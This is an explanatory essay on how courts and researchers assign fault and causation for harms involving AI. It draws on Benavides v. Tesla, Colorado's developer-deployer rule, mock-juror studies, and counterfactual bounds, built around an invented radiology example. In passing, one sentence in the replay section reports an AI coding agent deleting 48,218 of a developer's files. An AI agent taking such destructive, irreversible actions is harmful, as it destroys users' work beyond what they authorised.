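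For example, one juror may think that the doctor and the developer were equally careless, but that the doctor's hurried reading contributed more to the miss. Another may think that both contributed equally, but that the doctor behaved worse by knowingly skipping a required second look. Both jurors could assign 60% to the doctor and 30% to the developer. Only the first juror's numbers would reflect a difference in causal contribution, and no one could tell from the verdict whose reasoning prevailed.

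A party must also have done something legally wrong to get any share of the fault. In the invented example, the AI's wrong clearances lead to 30 extra missed cancers among 100 patients. If the developer tested the system properly and the product was not defective, the developer's share of the fault is 0% for each of those patients.

Each percentage also depends on who else was at fault. If jurors learned that the hospital had carelessly doubled the doctor's workload, they would have to take the hospital's share from the other parties. The developer might drop from 30% to 20%, although neither its conduct nor the harm its AI added had changed. The Shapley value also divides a fixed total, but it is based only on what each party added to the result, not on fault.

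### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The best-known fault percentage in a case about an automated system comes from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on April 25, 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that needs constant supervision. He dropped his phone while trying to book a flight and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides's estate and Angulo settled with McGee and took Tesla to trial in federal court in Miami.

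The plaintiffs argued that Tesla's design had let McGee stop paying attention. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes their two main theories. First, drivers could switch Autopilot on anywhere, including on a road with stop signs, although Tesla instructed them to use it only on limited-access divided highways. Second, the car checked for hands on the wheel, which is a poor guide to whether a driver is watching the road. A driver who ignored its warnings got a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot only until the driver shifted into park and back into drive. McGee got 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on the drive that ended in the crash. One of the plaintiffs' experts said that a longer lockout would have prevented the crash.

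The plaintiffs also argued that the car should have braked automatically for obstacles outside its lane. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, objects that such a system would also have braked for nonexistent threats, and that a car behind might then have hit the Tesla. This is a fair point about whether the design was defective, because a feature that prevents one crash may cause others, but it doesn't address whether the feature would have prevented this crash.

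Tesla argued that McGee caused the crash because he was driving the car himself. In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) pointed out that he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control and kept it from braking. The car detected his hands on the wheel throughout the last 20 seconds before the crash. In the last 75 seconds, it gave him one audible alert and four visual warnings, including one that it would not brake while he was accelerating. McGee had driven through this junction dozens of times and agreed that the car had stopped there only because he braked. He also admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. According to Tesla's tests, none of the top-rated cars of 2019 could have avoided the collision.

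McGee's foot on the accelerator is strong evidence against the theory about automatic braking, since the car would have had to override him to brake. It is weaker evidence against the other two theories, because it explains why the car didn't slow down but not why he was willing to look away. If Autopilot had been unavailable on that road, or locked after the strikeout, he would have had to do all the steering himself, and he might not have searched the floor for a phone at 62 miles per hour. Tesla called this speculation, and to some extent it is, because people also reach for phones in cars without Autopilot.

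McGee's admission doesn't settle the matter either, because it doesn't show whether he would have been just as inattentive in a better-designed car. A similar dispute could arise over a crash in Texas that killed a 76-year-old woman in her family's home. According to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down.

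Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025) reported the verdict on August 1, 2025. The jurors put 33% of the responsibility on Tesla and 67% on McGee, who was no longer a defendant. We don't know which of the plaintiffs' theories persuaded them, so we can't tie the 33% to a particular design choice. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) notes in a brief supporting Tesla that the trial was entirely about strict liability. The jurors therefore had to weigh a defective product and inadequate warnings against a different kind of wrong, a driver's recklessness.

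The jury valued the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million, including $70 million for Angulo. Tesla owed 33% of this, or about $42.6 million, which Insurance Journal breaks down as $23.1 million for Angulo and $19.5 million for Benavides's estate. Tesla paid only its own share because Florida has largely abandoned joint and several liability. In a state that kept the rule, a finding of 33% could have made Tesla liable for nearly the whole $129 million, minus any credit for McGee's settlement.

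The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing the total to about $243 million. Punitive damages punish a defendant instead of compensating the plaintiff, so Tesla's 33% share did not reduce them. More than four-fifths of what Tesla owed was therefore punishment for its conduct rather than its share of the plaintiffs' losses. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, according to Electrek (2026).

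Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, arguing among other things that McGee's share of the fault should be 100%, or at least much closer to 100% than to 67%. She refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. In July, those states' attorneys general asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages, Electrek reported. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

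The 33% also matters for the punitive damages. Tesla argues that Florida law caps them at three times its own share of the compensatory damages, or about $128 million. If the cap were based on the full $129 million, it would be about $387 million, well above the punitive award. Tesla also argues that the Constitution limits the punitive damages to the amount of its share, $42.6 million.

The Washington Legal Foundation goes further and argues that a company shouldn't owe any punitive damages when a third party bears most of the fault. But McGee's 67% shows only that the jurors thought his part was larger than Tesla's, which doesn't measure how bad Tesla's conduct was. With a more careful driver, Tesla's percentage would probably have been higher for the same car and the same warnings.

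The result would also have been very different if McGee himself had sued. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and that a driver found 67% at fault would recover nothing in most states. With the same split and a $100,000 injury, McGee would get $33,000 under pure comparative fault and nothing under a 50% or 51% bar. Many cases never produce a percentage because the parties settle. Tesla settled another suit over an Autopilot death in September 2026, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026).

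### One percent for a removed speed limiter

Another Florida jury assigned Tesla only 1% of the fault, in a case that involved no AI. WLRN's *Appeals court says Tesla only 1% responsible in lawsuit* describes how the parents of 18-year-old Barrett Riley had Tesla's mechanics limit his Model S to 85 miles per hour in March 2018. A few weeks later, Riley went back and had the limiter removed. In May he lost control at 116 miles per hour while trying to pass a friend's car, and he and a passenger died. In 2022 a jury found that Tesla had been negligent about the limiter and set the damages at $10.5 million, of which Tesla's share was $105,000.

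The causal link here looks at least as direct as in *Benavides*, because the car could not have reached 116 miles per hour with the limiter on. It seems likely that the jurors thought driving at 116 was far worse than removing a limiter at a customer's request, in which case the 1% is mostly a judgment about conduct. They may instead have thought that Riley would have had a fatal crash at 85 as well. So we can't conclude that Autopilot contributed 33 times as much to one crash as the missing limiter did to the other.

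In a separate claim, Riley's father argued that the car's battery pack should have contained a fire retardant. His expert testified that a retardant could have kept the fire from spreading to undamaged batteries, but not that Riley would have survived the fire that had already started. The claim failed for lack of evidence of but-for causation, so a jury had no share of fault to assign on it.

### Colorado's rule for developers and deployers

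The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires courts to divide fault between an AI system's developer and its deployer (the customer using it) according to their relative fault. The rule, section 6-1-1707 of the state's statutes, covers lawsuits under state anti-discrimination law over important decisions, such as hiring, that an automated system "materially influenced". The bill replaced the state's earlier AI law and applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027.

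For example, suppose an employer uses a developer's screening tool and unlawfully rejects an applicant because of her age. The developer can be liable only if the tool materially influenced the decision and the employer used it in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed or otherwise provided for. If the employer screened applicants with a shift-scheduling tool, and the developer had not provided for that use, the developer would owe nothing under this section. The employer would remain liable for its own acts in either case.

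The section doesn't create joint and several liability, but it leaves in place any that existing law allows. It also voids contract terms that would make one company cover the other's share of liability for the discrimination, unless the customer used the tool in an unsupported way and the developer met its other duties under the law. A large developer therefore can't use its standard terms to pass its whole share to a small employer.

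"Materially influenced" is a causal condition, and the attorney general may adopt rules to clarify it. Once it is met, the statute divides liability by fault, so the developer of a tool that nearly determined a decision could still bear only a small share if the employer behaved much worse. The rule would not cover the patient with the missed cancer, because her claim isn't about discrimination.

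### Do the percentages track contribution?

Nobody can check the 33% in *Benavides*, because nobody knows the true contributions. In an experiment, researchers can at least decide the facts of the case. Nguyen and colleagues gave each of their 199 mock jurors two of four invented cases, each with a $100,000 loss. In the first phase, participants divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. In the second, they learned that the AI could not bear fault and divided it again among the other three. In the third, they learned some rules on compensation and could see on a calculator what their percentages would cost each party.

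The 36% of participants who blamed the AI did so more often when it had contributed to the harm. In one case, an AI system reproduced parts of an unpublished novel that an editor had uploaded, and 39.6% of the judgments gave the AI some fault. In another, an agent fixing a restaurant's website deleted a neighboring store's records, and the figure was 37.1%. The figure was 15.6% in a case where a scammer had several cloned recordings, only one of them from the AI, and used one to fake a kidnapping. In the last case, 9.5% of the judgments gave the AI some fault even though it had done no harm. A man had damaged his kidneys by fasting on a friend's advice while also following a safe diet plan from the AI.

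The sizes of the percentages are less reliable. Participants answered yes-or-no questions about whether each party had helped cause the harm, had an obligation to prevent it and could have prevented it. Nguyen and colleagues then compared pairs of parties that a participant had judged to be unintentional causes. When the participant's answers gave one party more of the obligation and ability to prevent the harm, that party got at least as much fault as the other in 84% of pairs, compared with 58% when the percentages were shuffled at random. But when the answers about two parties were identical, their shares were within 10 percentage points of each other in only 37% of pairs, compared with 27% for random shuffling.

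So these jurors were fairly good at ranking the parties but poor at giving similar parties similar numbers. Their ranking also doesn't show that they measured causal contribution. Each participant considered every party in these pairs a cause, so the parties differed in what they should and could have done.

In the second phase, some of the AI's share "leaked" to the victim or the user, and the estimate of how often this happened ranges from 27% to 73%. Three participants show why. All of them started by giving the victim 10%, the deployer 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%, but they gave different answers in the second phase:

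| Participant | Victim | Deployer | User | Leak if the deployer should absorb the AI's whole share? | Leak if everyone should absorb it in proportion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P167 | 10% | 55% | 35% | No | No |
| P099 | 12% | 47% | 41% | Yes | No |
| P033 | 25% | 30% | 45% | Yes | Yes |

By the first standard, blame leaked in 71 of 97 judgments, or 73%. By the second, it leaked in 26 of 95, or 27%. Nguyen and colleagues excluded two judgments from the second count because those judgments put all the fault on the AI, which left nothing to scale up. The two figures come from different baselines, so they aren't the ends of a margin of error, and choosing between them is partly a legal question.

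If an AI is like an employee, the deployer should bear the AI's whole share of fault, as employers do. In *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), a Pennsylvania court added an employee's 19% to the employer's 45%. If the AI is like a bankrupt defendant, courts usually spread its share in proportion. P033's answer would hurt the victim under either standard. Under pure comparative fault, the victim's recovery would drop from $90,000 to $75,000, and about $13,000 of that loss would remain even after allowing for proportional scaling.

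Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users that carelessly deploy or use generative AI. That would help a victim collect when blame shifts to a user who has no money, but not in the 24% of these judgments in which blame shifted only to the victim.

Madeleine Clare Elish described a related problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). The front of a car crumples to protect the people inside. In Elish's metaphor, the human operator absorbs the blame for an accident and so protects the technology, even when the operator had little control over it. McGee is not a very convincing example, because he was steering and accelerating and could have stopped by braking. Tesla also had to pay a very large award, even though McGee got most of the fault.

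In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (Awad et al., 2020), participants read about cars that killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control. When only one of the two made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. If jurors do the same, they will assign the machine too small a percentage when both contributed.

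However, Nguyen and colleagues cite a later experiment by Franklin and colleagues (2021), in which people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation tested. So there is no standard correction to apply to a jury's percentages. McGee's 67% share of the fault fits the pattern that Awad and colleagues found, but it also fits the simpler explanation that he behaved much worse than Tesla.

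Jurors might also choose their percentages to reach a result they want. A juror in a state with a 50% bar who thinks the victim deserves something has a reason to assign the victim 49% of the fault. One participant lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49% after learning the rule, but gave the same explanation as before. Another raised the deployer's share from 10% to 51%, just enough to make it liable for everything the victim could recover, and justified this by assuming something about the company's assurances that was not in the case.

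Such changes were rare. Among participants who learned a rule with a cutoff, 10 of 258 judgments crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 among those who had not learned it. After adjustment for participants' starting points, learning a cutoff rule raised the chance of ending on the victim's side of the cutoff by an estimated 3.9 percentage points. The effect may be larger in real trials. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study by Best and Donohue (2012), which found that juries in states with a 51% bar were less likely to put more than half the fault on the victim than juries in states with pure comparative fault. That study could not rule out other differences between the states. The mock jurors, though, were online participants with college degrees who read one paragraph about each case and did not deliberate as a jury.

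*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), by Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, comes closest to the invented example. Mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. The jurors sided with the patient more often when an AI had found the abnormality than when the AI had missed it too. They decided only whether the radiologist was liable and didn't assign percentages, but the result shows that AI advice can affect a judgment of fault.

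In the invented example, doctors miss 50 cancers that the AI flags and 60 that it wrongly clears. Juries would probably be harsher on the doctors who missed the flagged cancers. This makes sense as a judgment about fault, since a correct flag is evidence that a careful doctor could have seen the cancer. But if one of those doctors would have missed the same cancer without the AI, the flag would have made the doctor look more careless without changing what happened to the patient.

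## Would this harm have happened without the AI?

When a patient's lawyer argues that the doctor would have found her cancer without the AI, the claim is about a reading that never took place. We have to infer its result from a model of how the doctor, the scan and the AI's advice interact, or from data about other patients. Often we can only estimate a range for the probability that the doctor would have found the cancer.

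### A small causal model

The standard tool is a structural causal model. It has a set of variables, an equation for each variable showing how it depends on the others, and background conditions set outside the model.

In one model of the 100 scans that the AI wrongly clears, each tumour has a visibility from 0 to 9, with ten scans at each level. The doctor finds the tumour if its visibility plus the doctor's attention is at least 10. Attention is 7 when the doctor works alone and drops to 4 when the AI has cleared the scan. So doctors alone miss the 30 tumours at levels 0 to 2, and doctors with the AI miss the 60 at levels 0 to 5. Both figures match the table.

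Suppose a doctor missed one patient's cancer after the AI cleared her scan. We can work out the counterfactual in three steps. First, we infer the background conditions from what happened. Since the doctor missed the tumour, its visibility was 5 or less. Second, we remove the AI's clearance and leave the visibility unchanged. Third, we recompute the result. The doctor's attention is back at 7, so they find the tumour if its visibility was 3, 4 or 5. Those are three of the six possible levels, so there is a 50% chance that a doctor alone would have found it. If an expert later examines the image and rates the visibility, we can say for certain whether the doctor would have found the tumour (as they would at 4) or missed it (as they would at 1).

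A different model also fits the same table. Suppose doctors distrust the AI's all-clear on the murkiest images, levels 0 to 2, and order an ultrasound, which finds the tumour. At levels 3 to 8 they trust the all-clear and miss the tumour, and at level 9 the tumour is too obvious to miss. This also gives 60 misses with the AI and 30 without. But a doctor alone would have found all 60 of the cancers missed with the AI, so the answer for our patient is now 100%.

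We could never learn which model is right by counting more misses. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) constructs a similar pair of models for a medical AI. Both match every observed treatment effect, but they imply opposite treatment choices once a second drug holds the patients' blood pressure at a fixed level.

### How far a trial narrows the answer

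We have been calculating the probability of necessity. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define it as the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without the exposure, given that both did occur. For the patient, this is the probability that a doctor alone would have found her cancer, given that the AI cleared her and her doctor missed the cancer.

Tian and Pearl also worked out the narrowest range that the data allow if we don't commit to a particular model. Suppose the rates in the table come from a large trial in which chance decided whether the doctor saw the AI's advice, as researchers have done with judges who decide on bail. If p₁ is the rate of misses with the AI and p₀ the rate without it, the bounds are:

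- Lower bound: (p₁ − p₀) / p₁, or 0 if that is negative
- Upper bound: (1 − p₀) / p₁, or 100% if that is more than 100%

On the 100 wrongly cleared scans, p₁ is 0.6 and p₀ is 0.3. Doctors alone miss 30 of these cancers, so at most 30 of the 60 misses with the AI would have happened anyway, and the lower bound is 50%. Doctors alone find the other 70, which could include all 60 cancers missed with the AI, so the upper bound is 100%. The two models above are at opposite ends of this range.

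For all 1,000 scans, p₁ is 0.11 and p₀ is 0.15, which gives bounds of 0 and 100%. The trial's overall result is therefore consistent with the AI having caused none of the 110 misses or all of them.

To see why, we can sort the patients by what would happen to them with and without the AI. The trial fixes the totals but leaves a lot of freedom within them:

| | Missed either way | Missed only with the AI | Missed only without the AI | Found either way |
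|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 wrongly cleared, fewest misses caused | 30 | 30 | 0 | 40 |
| 100 wrongly cleared, most misses caused | 0 | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| 900 flagged, fewest misses caused | 50 | 0 | 70 | 780 |
| 900 flagged, most misses caused | 0 | 50 | 120 | 730 |

The AI therefore caused at least 30 of the 110 misses, or 27%. The overall totals gave a lower bound of 0, and we raised it by separating the scans by the AI's output. A hospital can do this in a real trial by running the AI on the control group's scans without showing anyone the results. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) develops the general idea that partial knowledge of the causal structure tightens the bounds by ruling out some possibilities.

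To get a single number, we have to assume something about individual doctors. One possible assumption is that a wrong all-clear never helps a doctor find a cancer they would have missed alone, and a correct flag never makes a doctor miss one they would have found. Statisticians call this kind of assumption monotonicity. Under this assumption, the two "fewest" rows in the table are the correct ones, so the AI caused exactly 30 of the 110 misses and prevented 70.

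The assumption about flags seems fairly safe, though it could fail if the AI marks a harmless spot on the right scan and the doctor dismisses it and stops looking. The assumption about all-clears is less safe, since some doctors surely look harder when they disagree with the AI. A trial could refute it, for instance if one group of doctors missed fewer of these cancers when the AI clears the scan, but couldn't confirm it, because nobody can observe the same reading both with and without the advice. If either assumption fails, the AI caused more than 30 misses and also prevented more than 70.

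Combining a trial with everyday records can sometimes show what caused a harm when the trial alone can't. Tian and Pearl illustrate this with an invented lawsuit over a drug. In the trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 without it, which suggests that the drug caused only 2 in 16 of the deaths among its users, or 12.5%. Outside the trial, where patients choose for themselves, 2 of every 1,000 users and 28 of every 1,000 non-users die. The trial implies that if nobody took the drug, 14 in 1,000 of the whole population would die, or 28 people in a population of 1,000 users and 1,000 non-users. The non-users already account for all 28 deaths, so none of the users would have died without the drug, and it caused both of the deaths among them.

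Tian and Pearl made up these numbers to illustrate the point, and real data would rarely be so decisive. But many hospitals let doctors decide when to consult an AI, and one that also ran a trial could combine the two kinds of data in the same way.

### Net benefit and individual harm

The AI in the example is good for patients on the whole, but it could still have harmed this one. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover on their own. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, so a trial that counts recoveries can't distinguish them. But the first treatment kills no one, while half of the patients killed by the second, or 10% of all patients, would have recovered without it.

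Richens and colleagues define the harm of an action by comparing it with a default action, such as no treatment. They count only the cases in which the person would have been better off under the default, and average the difference. They calculate benefit the same way, using the cases in which the person would have been worse off under the default. They prove that an action's average effect equals its benefit minus its harm.

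Compared with using no AI, the AI in the example reduces misses by an average of 40 per 1,000 scans. It could do this by preventing 70 misses and causing 30, or by preventing 150 and causing 110. A trial measures only the net reduction of 40, so even a large, well-run trial can't rule out harm to individual patients.

Doctors generally think it is worse to injure a patient than to fail to save one, so many people would disagree that a hospital should care only about the total. Richens and colleagues allow for this by giving harm extra weight. If the AI caused 30 misses and prevented 70, the hospital should switch it off only if it considers a miss the AI causes more than about 2.3 times as bad as one the AI would have prevented. If the AI caused 110 and prevented 150, a factor of about 1.4 would be enough. So a hospital that gives harm extra weight may need to know how many misses the AI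 caused and how many it prevented, which it can't learn from its trial.

Richens and colleagues also apply their method to the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole. In their model, a dose slightly below the most effective one reduces the expected harm by 90% and the drug's effect by only 2%. But this result depends on the model's assumptions about how the same patient would respond to two different doses, which the drug trials couldn't measure.

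### Harm that comes sooner

Epidemiologists call the lower bound, (p₁ − p₀) / p₁, the excess fraction: the share of harm among the exposed that exceeds the rate among the unexposed. Researchers often describe it as the share of cases "attributable" to an exposure. As we have already seen, it can be too low for that because an exposure may prevent some cases while causing others. *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) gives another reason, which applies even to an exposure that never helps anyone.

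Greenland and Robins consider soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear test, 24 of whom develop leukaemia within 20 years. Without the radiation, 18 would have developed it in that time, so the excess fraction is 6 out of 24, or 25%. If the radiation gave leukaemia to six soldiers and did not affect the others, it caused 25% of the cases. But it might instead have made every case appear five years earlier. In that scenario, the six latest cases would have appeared after the 20 years without the radiation, so the excess is still six, but the radiation contributed to all 24. They call the share of cases to which the exposure contributed the etiologic fraction. It is 25% in the first scenario and 100% in the second, and we could not tell which is true even with a perfect comparison group.

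Rabies is an extreme example. Before modern life support, it killed everyone who developed symptoms, so it caused 100% of those deaths. But over a 120-year period, all of the victims would have died even without rabies, so the excess fraction is zero.

Timing matters if the harm is death, though not much if it is a missed cancer. Suppose a wrong all-clear from the AI delays a patient's treatment, and she dies in the sixth year instead of the ninth. A study that counts deaths over ten years would not count hers as an excess death, although the AI shortened her life by three years. According to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, courts treat something as a cause if the harm would otherwise have happened later. The same article calls it a common fallacy to confuse the excess rate with the probability of causation.

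### More likely than not

In an American civil case, the patient has to show that causation is more likely than not, meaning a probability above 50%. The lower bound on that probability exceeds 50% whenever the exposure more than doubles the risk, which is the basis for the rule of thumb that a doubled risk proves causation.

In the invented example, the AI's wrong all-clears double the risk of a miss, from 30% to 60%. If a wrong all-clear never helps a doctor find a cancer, the probability of necessity for our patient is exactly 50%, and she loses. If even one of the 100 all-clears did help, doctors would have missed only 29 cancers both with and without the AI. The AI then caused 31 of the 60 misses, or about 52%, and she wins. Her lawyer therefore has a reason to prove that the AI's errors sometimes save other patients. Chance alone could also easily move the rates in a trial of this size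 by several percentage points.

Some courts have nevertheless used the doubling rule as a requirement. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks* lists *Pozefsky v. Baxter Healthcare* (2001), in which a federal court in New York excluded an expert's opinion and noted that sufficient epidemiological evidence requires a relative risk above two. The Restatement takes the better view in a comment on section 28, which Open Casebook's *Restatement (Third) of Torts on General v. Specific Causation* reproduces. The comment accepts that a more than doubled risk is enough to put the question to a jury, but calls it "usually inappropriate" to require one. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking and lung cancer, gives the statistical reason. A relative risk below two puts the lower bound on the probability of causation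 under 50%, which doesn't show that the true probability is low.

The Restatement's own reason is that a plaintiff may differ from the average person in the study. Suppose we could sort the 100 wrongly cleared scans into a clearer half and a fainter half:

| | A doctor alone misses | A doctor with the AI misses | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 clearer scans | 5 | 25 | 80% |
| 50 fainter scans | 25 | 35 | 29% |
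| All 100 | 30 | 60 | 50% |

A patient with a clearer scan now has a strong case, and one with a fainter scan has a weak case unless she has other evidence, even though the AI and the trial haven't changed. The lawyers would argue about where to draw the line between the halves, and whether the doctor's experience or the time of day matters more than the image.

In medical malpractice cases, many American states instead compensate the patient for the chance she lost. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), the highest court in Massachusetts upheld an award to the family of a man whose doctor had carelessly failed to diagnose his stomach cancer. The jury had estimated that he had a 37.5% chance of survival at the time, so he would probably have died anyway, and the family received 37.5% of the full damages for his death.

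Suppose each missed cancer costs the patient $100,000, and leave aside whether anyone was at fault. If a wrong all-clear never helps, the AI caused 30 misses, or $3 million of harm. Under the more-likely-than-not rule, all 60 patients whose cancers were missed get nothing if the probability that the AI caused the miss is 50%, but $6 million in total if it is 51%. Under loss of chance, each gets $30,000 for losing 30 percentage points of the chance that a doctor would find her cancer, for a total of $1.8 million. This is less than the harm because the other 40 patients lost the same chance, but their doctors found the cancer, so they have no injury to sue over. Still, $1.8 million is closer to the harm than zero or $6 million, and it doesn't change drastically when one more scan in the trial goes the other way.

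### Harm that would have happened anyway

Like the but-for test, the probability of necessity fails to identify the cause of a harm that would have happened anyway. For example, a tired doctor might skim a scan the AI has cleared and miss a tumour that she would also have overlooked in a full reading. Philosophers call this pre-emption. In an example from Greenland and Robins, a machine gun kills a soldier ten seconds before an artillery shell that would have killed him explodes in his trench.

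*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) handles such cases with a definition of causation that Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed and Halpern later modified. An event is a cause of an outcome if both happened and the outcome would have been different without the event when we hold some other facts as they actually were. The cause must also contain no unnecessary parts. If we hold no other facts fixed, this is the but-for test.

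To apply the definition to the tired doctor, we need three equations:

- The doctor skims the scan if the AI has cleared it.
- The doctor makes an oversight in a full reading if they don't skim and are tired.
- The doctor misses the cancer if they skim or make that oversight.

The doctor skimmed the scan because the AI gave the all-clear. Without the all-clear, the doctor would have read the scan fully but overlooked the cancer anyway, so the all-clear fails the but-for test. Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, however, we can hold fixed a fact about what actually happened. The doctor never read the scan fully, so no oversight occurred in a full reading. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the all-clear, the doctor reads the scan fully and finds the cancer, so the all-clear was a cause.

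We hold that fact fixed to isolate how the miss actually came about. This may look like cheating, because a tired doctor who read the scan fully would have overlooked the cancer. The result also depends on how we set up the model. If the model had a single variable for "the doctor misses the cancer", with no distinction between skimming and overlooking, the all-clear would not be a cause. Beckers and colleagues accept that people can dispute such choices, but argue that they can't do so properly until someone writes the causal structure down.

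The definition also covers overdetermination, where each of two causes is enough on its own, as when a doctor and an AI both miss a tumour at the hospital that calls patients back only if both flag the scan. Changing one reading would make no difference but changing both would, so the two misses together are a cause and each is part of it. This agrees with the Restatement's treatment of the two fires. However, the definition gives only a yes-or-no answer and can't be used to divide the contribution between the doctor and the AI.

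If we accept this definition, the AI may have been a cause of more misses than we would count with the but-for test. Even if a wrong all-clear never helps, the AI may have led doctors to skim in some of the 30 cases where they would have missed the cancer anyway. It is less clear whether the AI harmed those patients, since they would have been no better off without it.

Beckers and colleagues define an event as harming someone if it causes an outcome that is worse for that person than an alternative outcome and also worse than a default level of wellbeing. They illustrate the choice of default with a case much like ours. An AI that is more accurate than humans overlooks an operable brain tumour, and the patient dies. The family and the hospital agree that the patient would probably have lived if a human had made the diagnosis. The family takes that outcome as the default. The hospital replies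 that using the AI was the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with results that could have occurred under that policy. More evidence about what would have happened with a human diagnosis would not settle the dispute, because the two sides already agree on that.

Richens and colleagues instead compare an action with a default action. Beckers and colleagues object that a doctor may follow the guidelines exactly and still harm a patient who has a rare allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, comparing the doctor's action with the default gives zero harm, because the two are the same. The same would happen with the missed cancer if reading scans with the AI became standard practice and we made that the default. Richens and colleagues respond that their critics' definition attributes harm to some harmless actions, and that nobody can compute it except in simple models.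 For a single missed cancer, we can easily avoid the problem with a default action by choosing "no AI" as the baseline, whatever the guidelines recommend.

### Can we replay what happened?

If an AI system's operator has kept the exact version of the model, its inputs and any random numbers it used, we can run it again and replace its output with another one. This seems to make it different from a drug or a dose of radiation, where nobody can go back and try the other option.

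Rerunning a case with a different AI output can show whether the harm would have happened anyway, if no human decision comes between the output and the harm. When Claude Code deleted 48,218 of a developer's files, no person acted between its commands and the deletion. Someone with a copy of the original folders could rerun the clean-up with a safer command and see whether the files survive.

With the missed cancer, we can replay the case with "clear" changed to "flag" on the screen, but we can't replay the doctor's judgement, because they now know about the tumour and can't look at the scan as they did that day. Asking them what they would have seen isn't much better, since they may be a defendant with a strong reason to blame the AI. In a long conversation with a chatbot, the same problem comes up at every turn, because a different reply would have changed what the user wrote next, and the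 rest of the log would no longer apply.

When we use what happened to predict the result of a change, we assume that background conditions stay the same. In their conclusion, Tian and Pearl consider this assumption reasonable for a physical device and roughly true of a patient's genes, but less so for people in an economy, who constantly react to events and to one another. This helps explain the difference between a stored model, which is like the device, and a doctor's attention at the end of a shift, which is more like the economy.

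To estimate whether the patient's doctor would have found the tumour without the AI, the hospital could mix the scan into the ordinary work of 20 other doctors who don't have the AI's help. If 18 of them found the tumour, that would be good evidence that it was easy to see and that the patient's doctor would probably have found it too. However, the other doctors may have been less tired. The hospital could also wait a year and slip the scan into the same doctor's work, again without the AI, but the conditions might differ from those on the original day.

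Beckers and colleagues describe a driver, Bob, whose automated car detects a stationary car ahead. The cars will collide in eight seconds, but the designers assumed that a driver needs ten seconds to take over, so the car steers into the safety fence without alerting him. He is injured, though less badly than he would have been in a collision. Bob says that he could have swerved around the stationary car if his car had warned him. In the manufacturer's model, the car could only hit the fence or do nothing, while in Bob's it could also have alerted him. Engineers could replay the car's software with an alert added, and a simulator could show how many drivers escape with eight seconds' warning, but neither would show whether Bob would have escaped.

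## Can causal contribution be split into shares?

Suppose an AI wrongly clears a scan, a doctor hurries through it, and the patient's cancer goes unnoticed. If either a correct flag or a full reading would have revealed the cancer, both failures are but-for causes of the miss, but that doesn't tell us how much of it was the AI's doing. Across many such cases, we can count how many misses would disappear if we corrected only the AI's failures, and how many if we corrected only the doctors'. These counts are useful for comparing the two corrections, but they are not shares of the misses, because a miss that either correction would prevent is counted twice.

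### Why the separate effects don't add up

Doctors miss 60 of the 100 cancers that the AI wrongly clears. Suppose that they hurried through all 100 scans because the hospital was busy, and that we also know how many they would have missed in three other situations:

| Misses per 100 scans | Full reading | Hurried reading |
|---|---|---|
| The AI correctly flags the cancer | 5 | 10 |
| The AI wrongly clears the scan | 30 | 60 |

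If the AI had flagged these cancers, misses would have fallen from 60 to 10, a reduction of 50. If the doctors had read the scans fully, misses would have fallen from 60 to 30, a reduction of 30. The two reductions add up to 80, but there are only 55 misses to explain, because doctors would have missed 5 of the 60 even if nothing had gone wrong.

The sum is too high because we counted some misses twice. Starting from 5 misses, the AI's error alone adds 25 and the hurry alone adds 5, but together they add 55. The other 25 happen only when both failures occur, so correcting either failure prevents all of them.

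We could rescale 50 and 30 to get 62.5% and 37.5%. But we could just as well rescale 25 and 5, the number of misses each failure adds on its own, to get 83% and 17%. A hospital that can afford only one improvement should ignore these percentages and look at the original 50 and 30, which show what each improvement would achieve.

### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. We imagine the failures occurring one after another, record how many misses each one adds, and average over every possible order. With two failures, there are only two orders:

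| Order | The AI's error adds | The hurried reading adds |
|---|---|---|
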